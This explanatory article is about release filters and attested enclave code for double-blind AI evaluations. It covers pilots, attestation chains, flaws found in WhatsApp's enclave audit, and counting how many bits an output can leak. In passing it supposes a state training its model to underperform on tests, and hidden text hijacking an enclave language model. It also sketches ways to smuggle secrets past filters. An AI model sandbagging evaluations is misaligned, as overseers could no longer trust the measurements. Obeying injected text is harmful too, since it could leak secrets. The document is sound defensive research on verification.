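# Enforcing pre-agreed output rules with attested and formally verified enclave code

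## What a release filter is and why two rivals would need one

A release filter is a small program that checks every piece of data before it leaves a sealed computer. Two parties who do not trust each other agree in advance on what may come out, and the filter enforces the agreement. The computer's hardware lets both of them check that this filter, and no other, is running. This suits any case where two sides want a joint result from secrets that neither will show, such as testing AI models.

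A company that has trained a model guards the model's weights. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produced, and anyone who copies them has the model. An outside evaluator guards its test questions because once the company has them, they can end up in training data, deliberately or by accident. After that, a good score may only show that the model was trained on the questions.

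The usual ways of running a test require either the evaluator or the company to expose its secrets to the other. If the evaluator sends its questions through the company's API, the interface through which programs query the model, the company receives them in plain text, and the evaluator is protected only by contracts and no-logging promises. If the company instead gives the evaluator the model's weights, it risks its most valuable property. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark. They also consider an earlier study by Xu and colleagues strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models it covered. In practice, then, the evaluator's secrets are mostly the ones exposed. A position paper, *Ensuring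 mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), argued that existing methods protect those secrets particularly badly.

The problem will probably come up more often. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require the largest AI developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028.

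### From the enclave to the filter

Whoever runs a computer can ordinarily read its memory, so a cloud company that rents out machines can, in principle, look at a customer's data while a program is working on it. An *enclave* is a region of a computer, or a whole virtual machine (a software imitation of a separate computer), whose memory the hardware is meant to shield from the machine's owner and operator. Much of the literature calls it a trusted execution environment. The processor makes a new encryption key each time the enclave starts, encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. An operator who inspects the memory chips finds only scrambled data. Intel and AMD sell server processors with this feature. Most AI computing runs on graphics processors, and Nvidia's H100 was the first of these to support enclaves.

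Hiding the data is little use if the operator can secretly swap the program, so the hardware also takes a *measurement* of the code and settings loaded into the enclave. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string that works as a fingerprint because changing even one letter of the program produces a different string. The processor puts the measurement into an *attestation report* and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. Anyone holding the maker's public certificates can then confirm that a genuine chip produced the report. Each party compares the measurement with the one it expects and hands over the key that unlocks its own data only if they match, a step called *key release*.

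The agreed program depends on other software beneath it. Trask and colleagues list the firmware that starts the machine, the core of the operating system, the first process the operating system launches, and the software that loads and isolates the application. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold, and a flaw in any layer can undo the protection the others provide. The parties have to trust the chip maker for the lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in code, because their source is closed and nobody outside the company can rebuild them.

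Even if all of this works perfectly, the enclave protects only the data inside it and does not restrict what its own code sends out. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of a program that forwards all its data to another server, which destroys confidentiality completely without breaking the hardware's encryption. The attestation report would still be genuine, since it would correctly show the hash of the leaking program.

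The enclave must therefore contain a *release filter*, a program that controls what leaves and through which every output must pass. The filter applies an *output rule*, the parties' prior agreement on which values may leave, in what form, when and to whom. Each slot the rule allows in the output, such as a verdict or a score, is a *permitted field*.

In the textbook example, the millionaires' problem, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal a bank balance. In Trask and colleagues' version, one of them starts an enclave with an open-source program that takes a balance from each, outputs the name of the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the program's hash before entering anything. The output rule allows only one field, with very few possible values, and the program is short enough for both to read.

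An AI evaluation is more complicated because each side brings code as well as data, and the code can itself be a trade secret. The developer has the inference code that runs the model, and the evaluator may have its own grading methods. *Double Blind Evals* proposes that each party redact the secret passages, while a tool checks that those passages call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can reach the network. An evaluator could then approve code it cannot fully read, knowing that the hidden parts cannot send its questions to the developer over the network.

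That takes care of the network, but the result is still supposed to leave. If hidden code helps produce the result, how much information that code could smuggle out depends on the result's form. A list of permitted functions does not limit that amount. A release filter is supposed to provide that limit.

### Two pilots

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of the procedure that used stand-ins for real secrets. The participants were the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Safety Institute, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, a software framework for working with data one cannot see. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's own model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, replaced the institute's confidential questions. Each side also provided a mock version of its asset in the same format,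 so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the asset itself.

The researcher submitted the test code with explicit policies on what could go in, what could come out and how the code could run. The policy on what could come out was effectively an output rule. People at both organisations reviewed the code and the policies, and signed all the code that would run. The enclave then ran the test on a rented Microsoft machine with an AMD processor and an H100, made the results available only to the researcher who had started it, and shut down.

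All this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time reaching an agreement. The process would probably take longer with a confidential model, because this one was public and its architecture was visible, which left little to hide or argue over. OpenMined later acknowledged, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the test had not reached the main milestone of two organisations protecting assets that were actually confidential.

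In August 2026, Google DeepMind put up Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap but proprietary model, for evaluation. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an independent auditing body, tested it with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel enclave and one H100, and the weights were sent into the enclave over an encrypted connection. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

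According to OpenMined, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google saw neither the questions nor the model's answers. *Double Blind Evals* describes a general method in which the evaluator receives "aggregate metrics", meaning summary figures. But in the AVERI run, AVERI decrypted the model's actual answers, and its staff graded them. This was presumably acceptable to Google, since any customer of the model receives the same kind of text.

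Approval worked much as in 2024. Under the published procedure, both parties review the code and agree on who will receive the result when they submit it, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve. The result is then released without further sign-off. AVERI took no payment. According to MINT Research, it afterwards gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and no safety score for the model became public. In writing that report, AVERI's staff, not a program, decided how much Google would learn about the test.

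Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of its design. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some proprietary code remained and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash, because each build requires private signing keys. Google also owned the model, operated the machine, and used its own services to sign and verify the attestation report. An evaluator who seriously suspected Google of cheating would have found that hard to accept. The pilot shows that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into one enclave, which nobody had managed before, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when one of them is determined to extract the other's secret.

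Some evaluators will also want more than a model's answers. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for the enclave company Tinfoil, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that lets an auditor record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Pour Demain tested the design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, and the protected version ran roughly a third slower than the unprotected one. Activations can reveal far more about a model's workings than its answers do, so the design includes controls that restrict and monitor what the auditor exports.

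### The same arrangement between states

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to matter most for highly sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or those run by government bodies. Using it for governments to test each other's models would be a small extension.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how countries such as the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping to an agreement on AI. If the two had promised to move slowly, each would want to know how capable the other's systems had become. A cap on the computing power used in training is one possible check, but tests measure capability more directly, and a reassuring result would give both sides less reason to race. However, neither country would send its best model's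 weights to a foreign power or be keen to share its test questions, since a good set of questions about weapons, for instance, could reveal what the people who wrote it know.

According to Scher and Thiergart, an evaluation of this kind has to meet three conditions. The model under test must be the one the country actually trained or uses, both sides' secrets must stay safe, and the test must measure what it is meant to measure. Enclaves help with the first two. The hardware can hash the weights and the model's code during the test, and an inspector can compare that hash with one from the system in daily use. The enclave also runs only code that both governments have approved. Scher and Thiergart consider this "nearly solved in theory" for basic evaluations. But an enclave can't ensure that the test measures what it should, and a country might train its model to underperform.

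Their larger doubt is whether existing chips would withstand a state trying to break them. Gloria Z distinguishes the two cases by adversary: commercial enclaves are designed to stop a dishonest operator from cutting corners, whereas a government intending to cheat on a treaty might have had access to the machines beforehand and might have leverage over the chipmaker. AVERI could accept some unread code and a verification service run by Google, but a rival state could hardly do so. Where the hardware is not good enough, Scher and Thiergart fall back on inspectors with access to the code or a data centre that both sides trust. Neither option needs new chips, but inspectors would see more than a government would like, and someone would first have to set up a data centre that both rivals trust.

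### A record with four fields

A company and its auditor, or two governments, could use an output rule under which one record leaves the enclave at the end of each evaluation and goes to both parties. The record has four permitted fields.

| Permitted field | What the rule allows | What the filter refuses, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | pass or fail | "pass, with reservations" |
| Capability tier | a whole number from 1 to 5 | 6, or 3.5 |
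| Score | 0.00 to 100.00 in steps of 0.01 | 87.431 |
| Note | 200 printable characters (letters, digits, punctuation, spaces) | an attached file |

Each of the four fields has a plausible use. A treaty might depend only on the verdict. The tier indicates roughly how capable the model is, the score allows comparison with last year's model, and the note lets the evaluation code give a reason. Checking the form of all four is easy, but a filter that checks only form would also pass a note that copied one of the evaluator's questions word for word, as long as the question was short enough. The last digits of the score could also encode other information.

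Designers disagree about what would make such a filter trustworthy. Some think it is enough for both parties to agree on the code and for the attestation report to show the hash of exactly that code. Others rely on keeping the output small, because a single verdict or tier can carry very little hidden information, whatever the code does. A third group would build the release rule into the programming language, so that the compiler rejects any program that breaks it. A fourth group expects some leaks to get past every advance check, and therefore wants a lasting record of each release that the parties can inspect afterwards.

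## The first view: agreed code with a checked hash is enough

On this view, a release filter needs no guarantee beyond agreed code and a checked hash. If both parties have read the whole program that will run in the enclave, and it only ever sends out a verdict, then nothing else can leave while it runs, because it contains no instruction to send anything else. If somebody swaps in a program that sends more, the measurement (a hash of the code) changes, and neither party hands over its key.

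This argument underlies the "auditor in a box", a 2026 design in which a language model with public weights runs inside an enclave and answers agreed questions about private data. It also underlay the 2024 trial with Anthropic, where people at both organisations read the code and signed it. The approach is appealing largely because the same check works for any program, whether it compares two bank balances or grades thousands of model answers. Nobody has to learn a new programming language or limit the result to a few bits.

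However, the parties read source code, and they receive a result from a machine in somebody else's building. Several steps connect the code to the result, and a gap in any of them defeats the argument.

### From source code to a signed result

The processor runs a binary, which a compiler makes from the source. Whoever controls the machine that compiles it can add code that does not appear in the source. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) cites the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which attackers broke into a software company's build server and added their own code to updates that many companies and government bodies installed. Reading the source code would not have revealed the attack, because the source had not changed.

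The usual remedy is a *reproducible build*, which means that anyone who repeats the build from the same source gets an identical binary, and so an identical hash. Each party compiles the agreed source on its own machine. If the hashes match, neither party has to trust the other's compiler, though both could still be using the same corrupted one. Each party later checks the attestation report for that hash, or for one computed from it.

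Next the hardware measures what it loads. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes what the three main technologies cover:

| Technology | What the hardware hashes at the start | How later code can enter the record |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, which protects part of one program | the enclave's initial contents (a value called MRENCLAVE) | the enclave's own code has to check whatever it loads |
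| AMD SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine | the machine's initial memory (MEASUREMENT) | a virtual security chip inside the machine, walled off from its operating system, keeps extra registers |
| Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine | the machine's initial memory (MRTD) | runtime registers that TDX itself provides (RTMRs) |

The registers in the last column are append-only. Software can add to them but can't set them to a value of its choice, because every addition follows one rule:

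new register = H(old register ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Say the register starts at zero and the machine loads an operating system and then a release filter. After the first step, the register holds H(0 ‖ H(operating system)). After the second, it holds the hash of that value joined to H(filter). Anyone who knows both components can recompute the final value. If a malicious component loads in between, its hash is added to the register before it runs, and nothing it does afterwards can undo that. Restoring the expected value would require a second input with the same hash, which nobody knows how to find for the hash functions in use. Loading the same components in a different order also gives a different value.

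The word "initial" in the table matters because a virtual machine's memory at launch may hold little more than the firmware that starts everything else. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of four levels: the chip, the firmware, the core of the operating system, and all the remaining software, including applications. The paper says that deployed systems, in their most basic form, concentrate on the first two. A release filter is at the fourth level, so an attestation report can be genuine without covering the filter.

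Before trusting a report, each party also has to know that it is recent and that it belongs to the machine the party is connected to. 2cVM, the system that Thijsman and colleagues built, handles both in one step. The party sends a *nonce*, a random number used once. A program inside the enclave makes a new public and private key, hashes the nonce and the public key, and puts both hashes into a free field of the report. The processor then signs the whole report.

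A correct nonce shows that the report isn't a replay of an old one. Without the key's hash, though, a dishonest operator could still pass on a genuine report from a real enclave and attach its own public key. The party would find nothing wrong with the report and would encrypt its secrets with a key that lets the operator read them. When the signed report includes the hash of the enclave's key, the party can see that the operator's key doesn't match.

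Key release happens only at this point. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which the model's owner, once satisfied with the report, uses the enclave's public key to set up a shared secret key, encrypts the model under that key and uploads it. Nobody without the enclave's private key can recover the shared key. The evaluator separately does the same with its questions, and the test begins once both the model and the questions have arrived.

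At the end of the run, the enclave can sign its output with a private key whose matching public key both parties have already checked. The signature shows that the result came from this run of this program and that the operator did not edit it. In the system built by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave also requests and publishes a fresh attestation report that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A customer or regulator who was not present can later confirm which model got the score, without seeing the model or the test.

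### A rule kept in a separate file

The example record from the previous section allows a note of up to 200 characters. If the filter reads that limit from a settings file supplied by the machine's operator, the operator could change 200 to 200,000 without changing the filter's hash. The parties could write the limit into the program, but then every new agreement would need a new build and a new expected hash. Several designs therefore keep one general program and bind the rule to it separately.

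Imamura describes how Confidential Containers, an open-source project, does this. When the virtual machine starts, the host computer puts the hash of a policy file in a field of the attestation report. A program inside the machine hashes the policy it received and does not start the workload if the two hashes differ. The host can choose a bad policy, but the parties will see its hash in the report and withhold their keys. They have to check the measurement of the machine, the hash of the policy, and the hash of the application listed inside the policy.

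2cVM uses a Commitment Manifest, a file that lists the participants, the pieces of code and data each will supply, how the pieces connect, and which output goes to whom. One participant sends the manifest to a supervising program in the enclave, which locks it and rejects any later replacement. The supervisor then signs the manifest with the key whose hash is in the attestation report. The manifest is not part of the measurement taken at launch. The parties can rely on it because the measurement covers the supervisor's code, which they have read and know will not accept a second manifest.

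A locked rule is less convenient than one the parties can amend, because if they find a mistake in it they have to restart the enclave and upload everything again. Thijsman and colleagues contrast their manifest with Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, where the specification sits in an outside governance service and participants can change it by agreement or an administrative vote. For two rivals the locked version still seems clearly better, because neither has to worry that the rule will change.

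Each participant's code runs in its own compartment, built with WebAssembly, a format first designed to run untrusted code safely in web browsers. The supervisor checks which outside functions a piece of code uses, such as those for file access, and discards the code if the manifest doesn't allow them. The two layers of protection together added about 6% to the running time of a simple matrix calculation and about 14% to that of a small image-recognition model. Database work that jumps around in memory took roughly twice as long, and WebAssembly caused nearly all of that slowdown. The attestation report takes under five milliseconds.

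The software is a prototype and omits the encrypted connection and the check on participants' identities that any real use would need. A more basic limit, which Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge, is that the system controls which channels exist but does not inspect what passes through them. A manifest could allow the four-field record to go to both governments and block everything else, but it would not stop the evaluation code from copying a secret test question into the note.

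In the auditor-in-a-box design, the separate file is a plan that both parties sign. It sets out the inputs, each step of the computation and the outputs. A step is either Python code, which the parties sign word for word, or a prompt for a named language model. Signing a prompt is a weaker agreement than signing code, because nobody can work out what a language model will do with any given input the way engineers can for ten lines of Python. This is especially true when the other side chooses the data and can practise on its own identical copy of the model. The last steps of a plan can therefore be ordinary code that checks the model's answer, and the parties can limit that answer to a single bit.

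Larger evaluations have several stages, perhaps with different parties at each. According to *Cove*, a framework presented in 2026, earlier projects designed a new protocol for every kind of audit and had to re-establish the chain of trust each time. *Cove* instead offers attested computations that people can join into longer workflows. One of its worked cases is "bilateral capability verification", which is close to what two governments would want. The end-to-end demonstration, on Intel TDX, covered a simpler case, a confidential benchmark.

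### What an attested test costs

Attestable Audits is the most complete version of the idea for AI benchmarks. It has three stages. In the first, which is optional, an enclave compresses the model and certifies that the compressed version came from the original. In the second, the evaluator's code tests the model inside a sandbox, a compartment that keeps untrusted code away from the rest of the enclave, and produces one aggregated result. In the third, the public uses the model through another enclave, which loads a model only if its hash matches the tested model's.

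Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's enclaves, which at the time worked only with ordinary processors. They had to compress Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, to fit it into memory, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the compressed model got 51.4% right in the enclave, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Part of the gap comes from compression. A certificate that one model came from another doesn't show that they behave alike, so testing the compressed model gives only indirect evidence about the original.

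The prototype produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but its price table implies that this figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubles the cost to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics processor's $0.12.

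Those numbers are high mostly because there was no graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected that using one would cut the overhead to perhaps five times. The pilot with Google has since used one, and protection slowed the far larger model in Pour Demain's test by only about a third, so overhead is no longer a strong argument against attested evaluation.

The design has a weakness that faster chips won't fix. The evaluator shows its test code and questions only to a regulator, so the developer can't read the code that will handle its model. It can read the open-source software around that code, and it knows that one aggregated result will come out. The attestation report includes the hash of the test code, but the developer doesn't know what code that hash represents. The first view assumes that both sides have read everything that matters, which isn't true of the developer here.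 Its protection comes from the form of the result, a single aggregate.

### When nobody can reproduce the build

Reproducible builds are hard to achieve. A compiler may write the current time, a folder name or the arbitrary order of files on a disk into the binary, so that two untampered builds of the same source code have different hashes. Hugenroth and colleagues report that Debian, a large volunteer-run version of Linux, needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. The share of its packages that nobody could reproduce fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release, and the remaining packages are probably the difficult ones.

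Some build steps can't be made repeatable. If a build signs one of its intermediate files, the signature normally contains fresh randomness, and removing that randomness can expose the private key. Signing also kept outsiders from rebuilding the operating system in the Google pilot. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) adds that the checker needs the complete set of build tools and about as much computing power as the original builder. A developer may refuse to give a rival those tools.

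An *attestable build* uses a report signed by hardware, instead of a repeated build, to show which source code a binary came from. The build runs inside an enclave started from a public image. A small supervising program records the hash of the source code before any of the project's own build scripts run, and accepts that hash only once, so a malicious script can't replace it later. The build then runs in a sandbox as untrusted code. When it finishes, the hardware signs a report that links the measurement of the image, the hash of the source and the hash of the binary. Anyone can check the report in moments.

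Hugenroth and colleagues used this on five Debian packages that had not built reproducibly, and on the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, without changing the projects' source code. Starting the enclave took about 42 seconds, and the builds took 14% longer (62% with a stricter sandbox). They also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches for sequences of messages that would let an attacker defeat a protocol. It found attacks only when the recipient skipped the checks. The model assumes that the enclave hardware works.

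An attestable build requires the parties to trust a chip maker, whereas with a reproducible build they only have to trust their own machines. The parties already have to trust a chip maker to run the evaluation, so the extra risk is small for a company and its auditor. For states, using an attestable build adds one more place where a forged report would do damage.

If the image that runs the build contains a corrupted compiler, the binary will be bad even though the report is genuine. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend a reproducible build for the first image, and *Kettle* (2026), a later system of the same kind, has one for its own program and for the virtual machine it runs in. The hard work of making a build reproducible then has to be done only once, for a single tool.

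The two methods can also be combined. Three enclaves from three chip makers can each run the same reproducible build, and if the binaries match, the result is sound as long as one of the makers is honest, even if nobody knows which. This protects only integrity. Schnabl and colleagues note that running a confidential test on several kinds of enclave makes the score more believable but the secrets less safe, since one broken enclave is enough to leak them. Two rivals could build the release filter this way, but would be unwise to use the same approach for the weights.

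### What the hash leaves out

The strongest evidence against the first view comes from WhatsApp's Private Processing, which already had attestation, code review and a large engineering budget. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. Meta built Private Processing to offer AI summaries of those messages, using language models that run in AMD enclaves with Nvidia graphics processors. The phone has the role of the suspicious party and sends the messages only after checking that the attestation report is acceptable.

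Before the launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for security flaws, including ones that Meta's own engineers could exploit. Six consultants spent a total of twelve working weeks on the review in February 2025, with full access to the source code and the machines. Their report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 problems, eight of them rated high severity. Several of the eight would have let an attacker run malicious code or steal messages while every hash matched.

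One involved a settings file that the virtual machine read from a disk supplied by the host computer, after the hardware had taken its measurement. The file set *environment variables*, named values that programs read when they start. On Linux, a variable called LD_PRELOAD makes a program load extra code before its own. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have put a malicious program on the disk, given it the name of a harmless data file, and set the variable to load it. The program would have run with full privileges inside the enclave and could have sent users' messages out through the logs. Because the measurement did not cover the disk, the phone would still have received the correct hash.

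Another involved the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. The host supplies them at startup, and they can contain small programs that the operating system runs. Hess and colleagues created a table for a fake device and used it to write a value of their choice into the protected machine's memory. The measurement did not cover these tables either.

Other flaws were in the way the phone, or the enclave itself, checked reports:

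- The reports contained nothing fresh from the phone. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and keys and used them to impersonate a genuine enclave from then on.
- The phone believed the security patch level that the firmware gave for itself, so compromised old firmware could have passed itself off as new. The chip's certificate, signed by AMD, contains a value the firmware cannot fake, and the phone did not compare the two.
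- The virtual machines running the language models did not check the graphics processor's own attestation report. A measurement of the virtual machine covers the processor and its memory, and the graphics processor has to prove itself separately.

The last point applies directly to AI evaluation, because the model's weights end up on the graphics processor.

Meta fixed all five of these before launch. The machine now accepts only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters drawn from letters, digits and a few symbols. New startup software compares the hardware tables with an expected hash, and the measurement includes that hash. Every report contains a random value from the phone. Phones compare the patch level with AMD's certificate, and the virtual machine verifies the graphics processor before the main service starts. Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly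 resolved four, and left eight that the auditors considered minor. Two of the four partly resolved problems were high-severity. Meta could not fully guarantee that the chips in its data centres were untampered, and outsiders still could not rebuild the virtual machine from source.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in its October 2026 update, describes the resulting chain. The measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, its startup options and a small first-stage file system. The first stage contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it. A loader in the main file system then checks any package that arrives later against a list of expected hashes. The attestation report includes a hash of the evidence for everything the machine has loaded. In principle this closes the gap between the second and fourth levels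 of the scale that Thijsman and colleagues use, since each layer checks the next.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) treats the problems as gaps in implementation, not flaws in the idea of an enclave, which seems right. The firm's rule requires everything an enclave loads to be either included in the measurement or treated as potentially hostile. A system that followed this rule perfectly would satisfy the first view's assumptions. An enclave for a single evaluation could also be much simpler than WhatsApp's, which has to serve the public, keep logs and take weekly updates.

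But the audit also shows how much work it takes for both sides to check the code. The dangerous parts were startup scripts and hardware tables, which few people would think to review as part of the program. The auditors needed twelve weeks of labour and the owner's full cooperation, and their client wanted to hear about every flaw. In a test between rivals, a party that finds such a flaw has a reason to keep quiet and exploit it. So each side would need its own audit of the entire virtual machine, and would have to repeat at least part of it whenever the software changed.

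### A matching hash and a wrong program

Even a complete measurement only identifies a program. The hash of a binary doesn't guarantee how the program will behave, a point Imamura credits to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble. When the code is secret, a party that receives just the hash learns only that a program with that hash is running.

Imamura's proposed remedy has nearly the same name as Schnabl and colleagues' system but examines code instead of AI models. An enclave runs agreed checking tools on the secret source and signs a report that ties their results to the source's hash. An attestable build ties the same source to the running binary. The other party then knows that the hidden program passed the checks, without seeing it. This could have helped with the unread code in the Google pilot. So far the prototype only checks the syntax of Python scripts and runs one standard security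 scanner on them. The code's owner could run many checks and show only the favourable results, so the other party should decide in advance which checks it requires. A clean scan is modest evidence. A mathematical proof about the code would be much stronger, and the same enclave could check one.

People can also miss a deliberate flaw in openly published code. Hess and colleagues imagine a Meta developer who alters the program that verifies the operating system at startup, so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. The system behaves normally in every test, so Meta approves the new version and publishes its hash. The developer then tries variations of a malicious startup file until one matches on those 4 bytes. This takes about four billion attempts, which a modern computer can easily make. The enclave then starts the malicious file and still reports the approved measurement.

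People reading a release filter's code could miss such things even though the filter is small. For example, the score field allows two decimal places. Suppose the filter converts the evaluation code's text to a number, rounds it, and checks that it lies between 0 and 100, but then releases the original text instead of the rounded number because of a mistake in one line. A score of 87.4300172 would pass, and the extra digits could encode part of a test question. Both parties would have read that line and built the same binary from it, so the hash would match on every run.

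## The second view: keep the output too small to hide much

On the second view, the parties should worry less about the code that produces the result and more about how many different results can leave the enclave. A score of 87.4300172 can leak part of a test question only because the recipient sees the extra digits. If only a pass or a fail could leave, the same faulty line of code would do little harm, and so would a malicious one. When few enough results are possible, only the filter at the exit has to be correct, and it can be very short.

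The last step of the auditor-in-a-box design can release a single yes or no, the smallest useful output. Even if text hidden in the private data takes over the language model in the enclave, at most one bit then leaves in that run. The designers imagine an outside auditor who sets up a question, such as whether a company trained on certain personal data, and then receives one bit a week.

They propose the same output for companies that search customers' conversations for signs of misuse. Customers may fear that the company is also searching for other things. The company would keep the conversations encrypted with a key that only the enclave holds. A first step inside the enclave would check each search instruction against a published policy, allowing a search for bioweapons but not one for political views. A last step would limit what the company learns from the search.

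### Counting what can come out

If an observer can distinguish N possible outcomes of a run, the run reveals at most log2 N bits. Two outcomes give one bit, four give two, and 1,024 give ten.

To see why, suppose the secret is one of M equally likely possibilities and a spy gets one guess. Without seeing the output, the spy is right with probability 1/M. If the output can take N values, the best the spy can do is prepare one guess for each. Those guesses cover at most N of the M possible secrets, so the spy is right with probability at most N/M. The output therefore multiplies the spy's chances by at most N, which means it leaks at most log2 N bits. This argument doesn't depend on the code, so it holds even for a program that the other side secretly wrote to cheat.

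For the example record with four permitted fields, the count is as follows.

| Permitted field | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 2 | 1 bit |
| Capability tier | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Score, in steps of 0.01 | 10,001 | 13.3 bits |
| Note of 200 characters | 95 for each character | 1,314 bits |

The numbers of possible values multiply, so the bits add up, to a total of about 1,331. The note accounts for nearly 99% of them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a good compression program could fit about a thousand letters of text into the 200-character note.

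Without the note, 100,010 different records are possible, or 16.6 bits. Rounding the score to whole numbers cuts its share from 13.3 bits to 6.7 and the whole record to just under 10. The parties can go further without losing information if the verdict and the tier follow from the score, for example if 70 or more is a pass. The filter can then compute both and accept only the score from the evaluation code. The record still has three fields but only 101 possible values, so it carries 6.7 bits in total.

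How much protection this gives depends on the secret. A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 128 billion bits. Even the full record with its note could carry only about a hundred-millionth of that, so almost any limit that keeps the output short protects the weights. The evaluator is at greater risk, because a short test question fits into the note. Some valuable secrets are only a single bit, such as whether a test covers a particular pathogen or whether a developer used a particular training method, and even a very short output could reveal them.

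### Silence, length and the clock

The outcome also includes when the record arrives, how long it is, and whether it arrives at all, because the recipient sees all three.

If the evaluation code can choose the second within an hour at which the result leaves, that choice has 3,600 possible values and adds 11.8 bits. A one-bit verdict that may appear at any second of the hour, or never, has 7,201 possible outcomes (two verdicts at each of 3,600 seconds, plus silence), so it can carry up to 12.8 bits. If the recipient can tell milliseconds apart, the timing alone can carry 21.8 bits. A file of any size up to a megabyte can have about a million different lengths, so its length alone can carry about 20 bits.

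The filter can prevent this by always sending a record of the same length at a time fixed in advance, such as exactly one hour after the start. The parties then have to decide what happens if the evaluation code crashes or produces nothing valid. The filter could send "fail", which adds no new outcome but makes a software fault look like a dangerous model. Or it could send a third verdict, "no result", which raises the field from 1 bit to 1.6. The extra 0.6 bits seem acceptable in most cases. Detailed error messages are much worse because they often quote the data that caused the error.

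Ryoan, a system that Hunt, Zhu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin presented in 2016, lets a user send private data, such as medical details, to a service whose code the user cannot see. It runs that code in a sandbox inside an Intel enclave. The code receives the whole input at once and cannot keep anything between requests. Ryoan pads or cuts the output to a length set by a fixed formula based on the length of the input, so someone watching the encrypted traffic learns nothing new from its size. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, count Ryoan among the systems that rely on restrictions set in advance.

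Ryoan solves an easier problem than the one two rivals face. Its output goes back, encrypted, to the person who supplied the data, so the contents don't need to be restricted. Between rivals, the recipient must not learn the secret, so the output still needs a fixed length, but the filter must also limit its contents.

The count also leaves out anything that only the machine's operator can see. Google ran the machine in the August pilot. An operator may be able to measure power use or watch traffic between the processor and memory, and the possible results of those measurements are hard to list.

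### A parser that accepts almost nothing

A *parser* is the part of a program that reads raw bytes and works out which values they represent. A *serializer* does the reverse. Most parsers accept slightly irregular files because their users want them to, but a release filter needs a parser that rejects them.

For the record without its note, the parties could agree on a format, or *schema*, of exactly four bytes. The first byte is the verdict (0 or 1), the second is the tier (1 to 5), and the last two are the score in hundredths (0 to 10,000). The filter works as follows:

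1. It takes the bytes from the evaluation code and rejects anything shorter or longer than four.
2. It checks each value against the allowed ones. If any is wrong, it rejects the whole record and does not try to repair it.
3. It discards the original bytes and writes a new record from the three numbers.
4. It holds the new record until the agreed time and then releases it.

The third step prevents the mistake with the score, because no original text is left to release.

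Four bytes can hold about 4.3 billion different values, of which only 100,010 are valid records. An ordinary computer can run the checking code on every possible value in minutes, so both parties can confirm that it accepts all the valid records and nothing else. Most programs have too many possible inputs to be tested this way.

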